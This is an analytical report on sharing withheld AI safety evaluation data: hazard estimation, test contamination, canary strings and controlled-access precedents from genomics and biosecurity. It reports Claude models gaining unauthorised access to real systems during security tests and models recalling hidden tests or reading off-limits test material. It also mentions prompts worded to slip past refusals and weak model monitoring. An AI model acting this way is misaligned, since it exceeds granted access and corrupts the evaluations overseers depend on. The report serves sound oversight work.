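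Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The conclusion still held, but the private examples weakened one of the arguments for it. If monitoring provides less assurance, the case for low risk depends more on models being unable to do much damage, and that will become less true as they improve. Someone with only the public version would have been too confident in the safeguards. Readers of the review now know that the missing examples make the safeguards look weaker, but they still can't judge how serious those examples are.

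Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic withheld much more from a later project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is closer to commercial confidentiality than to the hazard in a weapons test, although a company worried about a race to build powerful AI might see it as both.

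METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Like the metadata for a restricted dataset, the table shows readers that the withheld evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, which they need to know to interpret METR's findings. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

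An earlier pilot study involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a short statement that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers have to trust METR on this, but no longer have to rely on the companies' word alone.

Preparing records for an outsider can also reveal gaps in a company's own knowledge. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

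Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. No outside reader could go through a record of that size by hand, and readers would learn very little from the percentage of transcripts released.

### How to count availability in AI safety

These audits grade companies, or the descriptions in a few model reports. None has counted how many AI safety papers make their data available, as Anagnostou and colleagues did for ancient DNA papers. Most of the method for such a count could come from genetics.

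Auditors would first collect every paper and model report from a fixed period that presents new safety evaluations, using a search that others can repeat. They would list each evaluation separately, since one report can contain dozens, and draw a random sample. With a sample of 200, they could estimate a rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. The margin would be wider in practice because evaluations from the same developer tend to share a release policy.

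For each evaluation, two people would independently look for the questions, reference answers, scoring rules, model settings, transcripts and scores. They would code each item as open to everyone, available through a published application procedure, restricted with no procedure, or not mentioned. They would code the full question set of BioSecBench-Refusal as restricted with no procedure and its transcripts as not mentioned. They would code BioTIER's prompts as available through a published application procedure, at least until someone tested the procedure.

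The auditors should also record the reason given for withholding each item, and ask biosecurity or security specialists to rate the hazard from its description. Otherwise, a team that rightly withheld dangerous material would look as secretive as one that withheld harmless data out of habit. The most useful figure would probably be the rate for items the specialists consider harmless, such as BioTIER's 144 benign prompts.

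They would then have to try using the data. If the files are open, they could follow the links and recompute a published score, which would catch incomplete deposits like many of those Roche and colleagues found in Dryad. If the data are available on request, they could send up to three e-mails over three weeks, as Milia and colleagues did. Several senior and several junior researchers should send the requests, so that the results don't depend on one professor's reputation.

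Requests for hazardous data need more care. Milia and colleagues did not tell authors that they were studying data sharing, but misleading someone whose job is to vet applicants would be hard to justify. The auditors could instead state their purpose and stop once the holder approves or refuses the application, without receiving the files. Holders who know about the audit may be more helpful than usual, so the approval rate would be an upper estimate.

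To find tests that a developer ran but never reported, auditors would need the developer's internal list of evaluations, or help from a group such as METR that already has access to private records.

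## How much harm releasing evaluation data could do

Specialists need a way to judge how much danger a release would add before they can say which withheld test data are harmless. They have no agreed scale for this, but they can take most of the reasoning from the literature on information hazards.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists several ways true information can create risk, three of which apply to test data. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known that is unusually useful for causing harm. Someone planning an attack has many options to consider, so a pointer to the best ones saves effort even if all the details are public.

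### The case for withholding

A test of dangerous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. A reader can learn from the questions which steps experts consider difficult. The answers are even more useful, because experts have gathered facts scattered across many papers and checked them, which a novice couldn't easily do.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that if a project needs several pieces of information, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be practical know-how, which scientists seldom write down. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of laboratory troubleshooting problems, so its answer key probably contains a good deal of such know-how.

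Release is also permanent, whereas a lab that withholds its data this year can still publish them next year. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a hazard, and that even citing hazards already in print makes the details easier to find. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

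The harm from publishing evaluation data depends partly on who might misuse it. A well-funded state program could probably find most of the answers on its own, so publishing them would tell it little. But publishing even facts that an expert would find easily can matter if large numbers of unskilled people might misuse them, because many of those people would never have found them.

### Estimating the added harm

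A rough estimate has three factors:

added harm ≈ (chance that the material reaches someone who would misuse it) × (uplift beyond what that person could already get) × (severity)

When many people might misuse the material, the first factor becomes the expected number of them who get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published answer key reaches ten people who would try to cause an epidemic. Each already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and the key raises that by a tenth, or 0.0001. If an epidemic would kill a million people, the expected number of additional deaths from publishing is 10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

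Now suppose the owner gives the key only to 200 vetted researchers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it or passing it to someone who would. The expected number of misusers falls from 10 to 0.02, and expected deaths fall from 1,000 to two. If the ten misusers could easily find everything in the key elsewhere, releasing it adds no expected deaths, however many people read it.

Nobody knows the real values, and with severity this high, small errors in the other factors change the result a lot. The formula still helps identify what people disagree about. A lab and its critics may agree about how bad an epidemic would be and disagree only about whether the answers are already in textbooks, which a biologist with access to the answers could check.

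The severity of the potential harm also varies by topic. Lewis and colleagues compare research that hinted at how to make smallpox resistant to vaccines with the discovery of an apparently new botulinum toxin. Vaccine-resistant smallpox could, at worst, threaten civilization, while the toxin would more likely be a weapon of terror. Lewis and colleagues would therefore require stronger reasons for disclosing the smallpox research.

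Within a single evaluation record, most of the variation comes from the uplift factor. The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has measured these hazards.

| Part of the record | What a misuser could gain | Likely hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | A hint about which steps are hard, or a wording that gets past a model's refusals | Usually low, sometimes moderate |
| Reference answer | A solution that experts have checked | Low if textbooks contain it, high if few people know it |
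| Successful transcript | A complete worked method, including the dead ends | Often the highest in the record |
| Unpatched weakness | A way into a product or around its safeguards | High until the maker fixes it |
| Score | A hint about which model to use | Low |

The ratings apply when the subject is dangerous. A transcript of the model refusing or failing is usually much safer than one of it succeeding. Deciding what to release part by part is harder when the test mixes harmless and dangerous questions without labeling them. Marshall and colleagues complain that most existing benchmarks don't distinguish catastrophic risks from ordinary research that could be misused, or from benign knowledge.

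Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) decided task by task what to release from *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark of three biology tasks for AI agents. They published the scores, the scoring criteria and the results of human experts, but omitted the prompt for the most hazardous task. They also acknowledged that publishing the evaluation at all carries an attention hazard.

One of the team's reasons for publishing is that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. That reason applies to two of the tasks, but the paper elsewhere describes the third as having no published method. By the puzzle argument, a correct answer to the third task would be much more hazardous than correct answers to the others. The prompt for that task was also risky because the team had worded it to hide the request's purpose, though several newer models still refused it.

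Even the published results are slightly hazardous, because they show which models didn't refuse any requests. But publishing the results seems reasonable, since developers can't fix weak safeguards they don't know about, and anyone could repeat the experiment with a few prompts of their own.

### Whether test data add anything new

Many evaluation questions are only proxies for dangerous knowledge. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the developers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy filtered out the most sensitive information before releasing it, so a reader probably gains little from the questions. But a model's score on the filtered questions is also a weaker measure of the knowledge that people worry about most.

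Public models may also answer the questions already. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting misuse-relevant information from commercial models, despite the safeguards. Models whose weights anyone can download are another source. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one, from Reflection, that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, leaving about one in nine that it doesn't.

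An answer key can help a novice even when public models answer the same question, because a novice often can't tell whether a model's answer is right, and the key removes that doubt. The key adds least when public models answer the question correctly and consistently, which an evaluator can test before deciding what to release.

Secrecy can also hide a bad test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, points out that researchers often haven't established whether success on written or computer-based biology tasks predicts success in a laboratory. It adds that a program could solve some tests based on genetic sequences using simple features such as sequence length. Outsiders could discover this fairly easily if they had the questions, but if they saw only the score, they might take it as evidence of a dangerous ability.

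Readers can find and allow for some of a test's faults from its description, without seeing the hazardous prompts. In *ABC-Bench*, every model beat the median human expert, but the experts had to solve the tasks by writing code. Liu and colleagues say that experts would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand for two of the tasks, and that the set-up may have lowered their scores. Each average also comes from only 9 to 13 experts.

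In genetics, withholding data about a botulinum toxin limited who could study it, which made it harder to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than researchers first thought. In 2013, they reported a new type that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralize. Because nobody had a treatment, they got permission to publish without depositing the gene sequence. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Sharing the samples with selected laboratories corrected the error without a public release of the sequence.

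### What uplift trials have measured

Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices difficult computer-based or written tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts working without AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

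Laboratory work has given a different result so far. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with AI models whose safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks.

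The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues later combined evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Ordinary public material is a fairly strong baseline, so a released test set would have to add something to it to increase the risk.

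Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the trial participants' transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found an obstacle other than a lack of hands-on skill. Many readers had taken the trial as evidence that this lack of skill would hold novices back whatever a model told them. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 finished. If that count was right, most failures must have happened at the bench.

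But many of the 56 requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 participants used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was 41% (12 of 29), up from 21% (12 of 56) in the original count. The models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they think future trials could find more uplift.

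This is a good argument for letting qualified outsiders read transcripts. The published completion rates were accurate, but they supported a more reassuring explanation than the transcripts did. A government that relied on the reassuring explanation might have expected better models to make little difference.

None of these studies measured the uplift from a released test set, and apparently nobody else has either. Both trials compared people with and without a model. To measure the effect of a test set, researchers would give two groups the same models and internet access, and give one group the questions and answers as well. They could test people on a harmless topic that needs similar skills. They would probably also want a third group with only the questions, because an evaluator might release those and withhold the answers.

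The existing trials don't set a clear upper limit on the harm that releasing evaluation questions and answers could do. A model can respond to follow-up questions, which a fixed list can't, but the models in the laboratory trial were often wrong, while a good answer key is right. A few correct answers at the hardest steps could help more than weeks of unreliable advice, or they could be useless to someone who can't do the other steps.

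### Test-set contamination

Contamination makes an evaluation less accurate, so an evaluator has to judge this harm separately from the danger to the public. The direction of the error depends on the test. A model that has memorized the answers to a test of dangerous abilities looks more capable than it is, which may cause a false alarm. The error is worse when a model has learned to refuse the particular prompts in a refusal test, because it then looks safer than it is.

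For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of language models on data containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, especially sharply at around 100. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more, while extra training on fresh data weakened the effect. Popular tests are therefore at particular risk, because people copy them to many websites.

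Contamination is also widespread. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* and found base models (models that have had only their initial training) that could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the team gave no credit for those examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

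Publishing part of a test doesn't always inflate scores, though. *GIM* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the public and private parts of a reasoning test across 47 model configurations, and no model did suspiciously well on the public questions. The test may have been too new for its questions to have reached much training data. An evaluator could repeat the comparison with each generation of models and replace the public questions when a gap appears.

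A held-out part of a test is a weaker control if developers train on questions that resemble it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines reworded duplicates of test questions, which a search for identical text would miss. It also considers whether training on duplicates of some questions raises scores on others in the same test. If it does, training on the published half of a test can inflate scores on the secret half, even though no outsider has seen it.

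Models with web access can also find the material during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a research agent found traces of the benchmark on about 74% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Most of these traces were only metadata, but the agent found leaked answers for about 24% of the questions. On the more recent MedXpertQA, it found them for only about 1%. Removing a test from the training data wouldn't prevent this, so the evaluator would have to block the relevant websites or turn off web access.

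### Canary strings and private access

A canary string is a unique piece of text that evaluators add to test files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, uses a long string of digits and letters. Other evaluators included the same string in their own files, hoping developers already filtered for it.

Canary strings depend entirely on developers' cooperation. *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce the BIG-bench string. Google looks for text containing benchmark questions instead of filtering on the string. That can catch copies from which someone has removed the string, but only if Google knows the questions.

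A model that reproduces a canary may not have seen the test, because people have also quoted the string in blog posts. A model may also have trained on a copy of the test with the canary removed. Canaries are therefore more useful as a warning that a model may have seen the test than as proof of whether it did.

Evaluators can also use canary strings to detect leaks of private data. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same canary in its public repository and on every question in its unpublished set, then searches models' output for exact and near matches. A match is hard to interpret because the model could have learned the string from the public repository. A separate canary for the private questions would be more informative.

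A canary can catch cheating during a test as well. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in parts of the test environment that a model has no legitimate reason to read. If a model repeats one, the evaluator knows the model reached material it wasn't supposed to see, and shouldn't trust the score.

Approving each reader doesn't solve the problem, because a committee that screens applicants for malicious intent would miss people who might leak test questions without meaning any harm. An approved researcher who tests a commercial model normally has to send the questions to its developer's servers. The researcher might also store them in a folder that later becomes public, or paste one into a chatbot to check an answer.

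The developer is often an approved user, and it has the most to gain from a high score. Amin Karbasi of Cisco says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Qin and colleagues also report signs that some agents recalled hidden tests. Evaluators therefore need rules on storage and training in addition to vetting, or an arrangement in which the developer has its model tested where the questions are held and never keeps a copy of them.

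People can contaminate a human baseline too. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other.

Ancient DNA researchers also worried about contamination, but this made them more open with their data. Modern DNA gets into a bone before anyone publishes the results, and other scientists need the data to detect it. Publishing an AI test can itself cause contamination, so evaluators who worry about it have a reason to keep the test secret.

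Openness still helps to detect contamination in AI, but it doesn't always have to be about the test. Qin and colleagues want developers to report routinely how they removed test data from training, and to adjust scores for contamination.

### Hazards that expire

Software flaws are among the most dangerous items to publish, though the danger is usually temporary. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder hacking test in which models would find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

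A software flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed a fix. By then, descriptions of the flaw have probably reached the web, so it has also lost much of its value as a secret test question. An evaluator could agree to release a test based on such a flaw at a set time after the fix, with an extension if many users still run the old software.

Biological hazards can change over time, even though nobody can send out an update that stops a virus from infecting people. Lewis and colleagues note that information becomes more hazardous if a technique needed to use it gets cheaper. A new vaccine or antitoxin can reduce the hazard. Releasing an old answer key also adds less risk as public models get better at answering the same questions, though those models may raise the overall danger. A biological dataset therefore needs a scheduled date for another expert review rather than an automatic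 release date.

A weakness in an AI model can behave like either kind of hazard. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can fix the weakness for everyone at once, so a 12-month delay before disclosure may be long enough. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old copies, so someone could still exploit the weakness years later.

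## Controlled access to genomes and hazardous biological data

Geneticists who can't publish a dataset often deposit it in an archive that releases it only to approved applicants. Much of the human data from NIH-funded research goes into dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. The database holds people's genetic data together with information about their traits and illnesses.

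### How dbGaP releases data

NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026) explains that the process starts when the scientists who produced the data register their study. An official at their institution certifies that the data are suitable for sharing and lists any limits on their use. NIH expects scientists to register a study even when they can't share its data, so that others can find out it exists. A developer could register a withheld AI test in the same way.

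Each study has a public page and an accession number. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*, a study of repeated miscarriages, gives the number phs003971.v1.p1 and explains how to apply for the data. The "v1" identifies the version of the data and the "p1" identifies the set of participants, so later users can state exactly what they analyzed.

Applicants for dbGaP data must be permanent employees at about the level of a professor or senior researcher, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can't apply, but they can work with the data under someone who has approval. The applicant describes the project in a paragraph or two, and an official who can legally bind the institution co-signs the request.

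The request then goes to the dataset's data access committee, which consists of federal employees. The committee checks that the project fits what participants agreed to, that its purpose is clear, and that it won't harm or stigmatize a group. It can approve the request, return it for changes, or reject it with a reason. Many rejections have mundane causes, such as an inadequate letter from an ethics board or the wrong person named as signing official.

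Approved users accept NIH's data use agreement, which requires them not to identify or contact participants, not to share the data or anything derived from it, and to follow NIH's security rules. They must report a breach within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days. NIH posts users' names and research plans on the dbGaP website and can cut off their access if they break the terms.

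Access lasts a year. Users then either renew it, with a report on their progress and publications, or close the project and confirm that they have deleted the data.

### The European archive and consent codes

The European Genome-phenome Archive does a similar job, but it leaves the decision on each application to a committee chosen by the depositor. The European Bioinformatics Institute, near Cambridge, and the Centre for Genomic Regulation, in Barcelona, run the archive and store the data.

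Letting depositors choose the committee that controls access suits researchers who know their data and participants well, but it could also let them turn down a rival or a critic. The conflict of interest would be worse if an AI developer chose the committee for its own test data, because a reanalysis might show that its model was less safe than it had reported. dbGaP is the better model in this respect because its committees don't belong to the depositor.

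Under either system, committees have to compare each project with the participants' consent forms, which describe the permitted uses in many different ways. *Consent Codes* proposes a standard set of labels for the common conditions. The labels draw on a review of NIH's guidance and the conditions on datasets held by the European archive and by the Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts. One label allows general research use, another allows only research on a named disease, and others add conditions such as limiting use to nonprofits.

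The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health has since developed a machine-readable vocabulary for such conditions. If a dataset is labeled for nonprofit diabetes research only, software can flag a drug company's heart disease project before the committee reads the application. Evaluators could use similar labels for conditions such as "no use in training" or "no copying to outside servers".

### The withdrawal of pooled results in 2008

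Until 2008, NIH openly published tables showing how common each genetic variant was among all the people in a study who had a disease. Because the tables pooled these people's data, they seemed to reveal nothing about any individual. Then Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's genetic data could use the tables to tell whether that person was in the study.

Their method compares the person with the study group and with a similar outside population. For each variant *j* it calculates

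D_j = |Y_j − P_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

Here Y_j is 0, 0.5 or 1 for a person with zero, one or two copies of the variant. P_j is the variant's frequency in the outside population, and M_j is its frequency in the study group. D_j is positive when Y_j is closer to M_j than to P_j. A clearly positive average of D_j over many variants suggests that the person was in the study group.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.3 outside the study, and one of the study's 1,000 participants has two copies. That person's presence raises the expected frequency in the study by (1 − 0.3)/1,000 = 0.0007, so D_j is about 0.0007. Chance alone typically moves the study's frequency by about 0.01, so one variant is useless for detecting whether someone took part.

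The small differences add up, though. With *s* independent variants and *N* people in the pool, an efficient test of this kind separates participants from everyone else by about √(s/N) standard deviations, if the outside frequencies are accurate. In a pool of 1,000 people, 500 variants give a separation of 0.7, too little to identify anyone, while 100,000 variants give a separation of 10, which leaves almost no doubt about who is in the pool. Since the pool may consist of people with a particular disease, finding someone in it can reveal a diagnosis.

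NIH moved its pooled results behind controlled access that year, and other researchers followed. *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Johnson, Leslie and O'Donnell, 2011) surveyed 643 studies and found 144 that had originally offered at least 500 results or the full set. By July 2010, 35 of the 144 (24.3%) had restricted access further. This may be one reason so few association studies from 2010 included directions to their full summary statistics.

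Johnson and colleagues found several cases in which, despite the restrictions, other groups had obtained a study's results and published large numbers of them. It was unclear whether these groups had broken any agreement, because the agreements contained little about derived results. Even if someone takes such results down, copies may remain.

NIH imposed the restriction within weeks in response to a real risk, but took ten years to loosen it. In November 2018, it partly reversed its decision by making open access the default for pooled results again, while keeping controls for studies that institutions considered sensitive. NIH (2025) suggested that future guidance might list genomic summary results among the data that typically shouldn't need controls.

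### Delays, costs and reuse

Controlled access can handle many applicants. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts about 47,200 requests to NIH's restricted archives in fiscal year 2023, with an approval rate of around 78%. NIH's paperwork for dbGaP gives an average of only 4,430 requests a year. GAO's figure may include renewals and cover more archives, but it isn't clear that this explains the tenfold difference.

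NIH puts the annual cost of dbGaP's registration and access systems at $7.5 million. That is about $1,700 per request using NIH's count of requests and $160 using GAO's. The staff in the budget are mostly software developers, content specialists and managers, so it probably excludes the time committee members spend on reviews.

Applicants mostly complain about the wait. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* says the committee usually responds within several weeks, but the whole process of getting the data takes longer. Among the 80 dbGaP users surveyed for *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 37.5% said their first application took less than three months, and another 37.5% said three to four months. People who had applied more than once reported similar waits for their latest application.

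Some of the delay occurs at the applicant's own institution. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* describes several levels of internal review at the University of California, Santa Cruz, including one by lawyers. A simple application took two to three months on average. A request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry.

NIH estimates that completing an application for controlled-access data takes the investigator 45 minutes and the signing official 30, so a faster form would save little time. Shortening the waits between approvals would help more.

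A three-month wait would harm AI safety research more than most genetics research. A genome would still be useful after the wait, but the developer might replace an AI model before an outside researcher received its transcripts.

Committees also differ widely in how they work. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, reports that 11% of committees let one member process a request, while 37% involve every member. 41% require unanimous decisions. Most committees received fewer than ten requests a month, but 17% received more than 100. 71% of members said this work wasn't in their job description. An archive of dangerous AI tests would probably have to pay its expert reviewers.

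The system's scientific output is harder to measure. *DbGaP data access requests* reviewed 2,724 requests that NIH approved between 2007 and 2010. The data went to universities, governments, nonprofits and companies in the United States and abroad, for many kinds of research. But public reporting was too poor to show whether the research eventually led to medical benefits.

### Violations and how NIH finds them

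Recorded violations are rare. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* lists 38 among 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018, or about 0.09%. Some were NIH's own errors, such as a faulty configuration that sent users the wrong data. In others, people published before an agreed date, which posed no risk to participants.

GAO obtained details of another 40 confirmed violations from July 2018 to May 2024:

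| Violation | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Paper did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research outside the limits on reuse | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| Personal identifiers left in the data | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

These numbers are reassuring only if NIH finds most violations, and there is reason to doubt that it does. NIH learned of the violations from users' annual reports, users' own admissions and whistleblowers. It did not proactively check whether users had encrypted the data or restricted physical access to their servers. If a user didn't notice a leak or hid it, the leak would probably not appear in the table.

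NIH's committees imposed penalties, such as suspending access or requiring a plan to fix the problem, in eight of the 40 cases. They often imposed none on researchers who reported a violation themselves and quickly corrected it. That is sensible when NIH relies so heavily on self-reporting, since harsher penalties could discourage it.

Knowing who has the data also makes a partial recall possible. After one faulty release, NIH asked the 64 approved users who had downloaded the dataset to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them, and confirmed that they had done so.

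### Security and nationality rules since 2024

The US government now treats genetic data as a national security concern as well as a privacy one. GAO describes warnings from intelligence officials that foreign governments could combine genetic data with other records to build profiles for surveillance or coercion. Three of the experts it interviewed raised the possibility of pathogens that target particular populations, though one of them called this futuristic.

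In April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject new requests from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in those countries from the agency's controlled-access archives, starting on 4 April 2025. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending those institutions' existing projects (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*).

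None of the 40 violations involved the six countries, so the record of violations doesn't explain the ban. These countries accounted for about 7% of requests in 2023, and committees had approved their requests at about the same rate as those from elsewhere. NIH said that a few requests had raised doubts about who was really applying, and that it couldn't properly review more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries.

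The absence of known violations is weak evidence that the data were safe, because an intelligence agency wouldn't report its own misuse. But a ban based on an institution's location is crude, because it excludes honest cancer researchers in Shanghai and a hostile government could still try to obtain the data through someone at an American university.

In September 2025, NIH (2025) set common standards for its controlled-access archives, and the standards took full effect in February 2026. ImmPort, an archive of immunology data, now requires formal identity checks, review by federal employees and a signed agreement to access its controlled studies. Most of its studies are open to any registered user.

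NIH proposed a broader policy that December. It would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including genomes, unless participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and their institution judged the risk to be very low. To count as controlled, an archive would have to verify users' identities and review each request before releasing data. Requiring registration or providing nonbinding guidance would not be enough.

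Another approach is to let researchers analyze data without taking them away. The All of Us Research Program, which is collecting health and genetic data from at least a million Americans, keeps its data on a cloud platform. It carries out random audits and receives an automatic alert if someone moves a large amount of data.

Even so, DHInsights reports that government auditors were able to start downloading participants' data by ticking a box saying they understood the ban on doing so. The software couldn't distinguish permitted results from forbidden data, so the program relied on warnings and later checks. An AI company that let outsiders read transcripts on its own system would face a similar difficulty, because a summary in a reader's notes could contain the dangerous part.

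### The H5N1 papers

Scientists who study dangerous pathogens had no equivalent of dbGaP when they first needed one. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu affects ferrets much as it does people, so the results suggested that the virus might be able to cause a human pandemic.

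In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The full versions would go to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, including those watching for the same mutations in wild viruses.

Nobody had a system for deciding who qualified to receive the papers, in many countries and under different laws, or for stopping recipients from passing them on. Flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

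The change came partly because the revised papers were clearer about the risks and benefits, and the board had received new information. But there was also no trusted system for sharing the details selectively, so the practical choice was to share them with everyone or almost no one.

### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft researchers faced the same choice over a decade later, and this time built a system. Their Paraphrase Project tested the software that DNA synthesis companies use to spot dangerous orders. The team used AI to redesign toxins such as ricin so that the DNA sequence looked different but the protein might still work. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reports that virtually all the sequences passed when the team tested them on four companies' screening software.

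The team told the companies and spent ten months working with them in confidence. The resulting patches caught almost all the potentially dangerous sequences. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it isn't known how many would have been toxic.

*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. The rejection worked much like a deposit mandate, because the researchers now had to find a way to give qualified readers the missing data and code.

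Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, manages access to the material it was given. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most hazardous software. Applicants provide their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

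Under the plan, IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review indefinitely. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted tiered access for an information hazard.

This is probably the closest precedent for a withheld AI safety test. The material is hazardous because of what a reader could do with it, and the committee is not part of the company that produced the material, although that company funds the program. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI tools used in biology.

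There is little evidence yet on how well the arrangement works. IBBIS and Microsoft don't appear to have published how many requests IBBIS has received or granted, or how long applicants wait. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell a careful archive from one that rejects nearly everyone. IBBIS could publish the totals, as NIH does for dbGaP, without revealing anything hazardous.

### Protecting people who aren't in the data

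dbGaP mainly protects the people whose DNA it holds, while IBBIS protects everyone else. Both control who sees the data, but the difference affects almost every step.

Under privacy rules, the committee can start from a consent form. If participants allowed only diabetes research, it can reject a heart disease project without estimating how likely the project is to hurt anyone. A dangerous protocol has no such form, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who might catch an engineered virus. The committee has to judge the hazard, and label-matching software can help only after experts have rated the material.

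dbGaP's entry requirements ensure that someone is accountable. A professor whose employer has co-signed the application risks their career by mishandling the data, which should discourage carelessness. But the requirements are a weak test of intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

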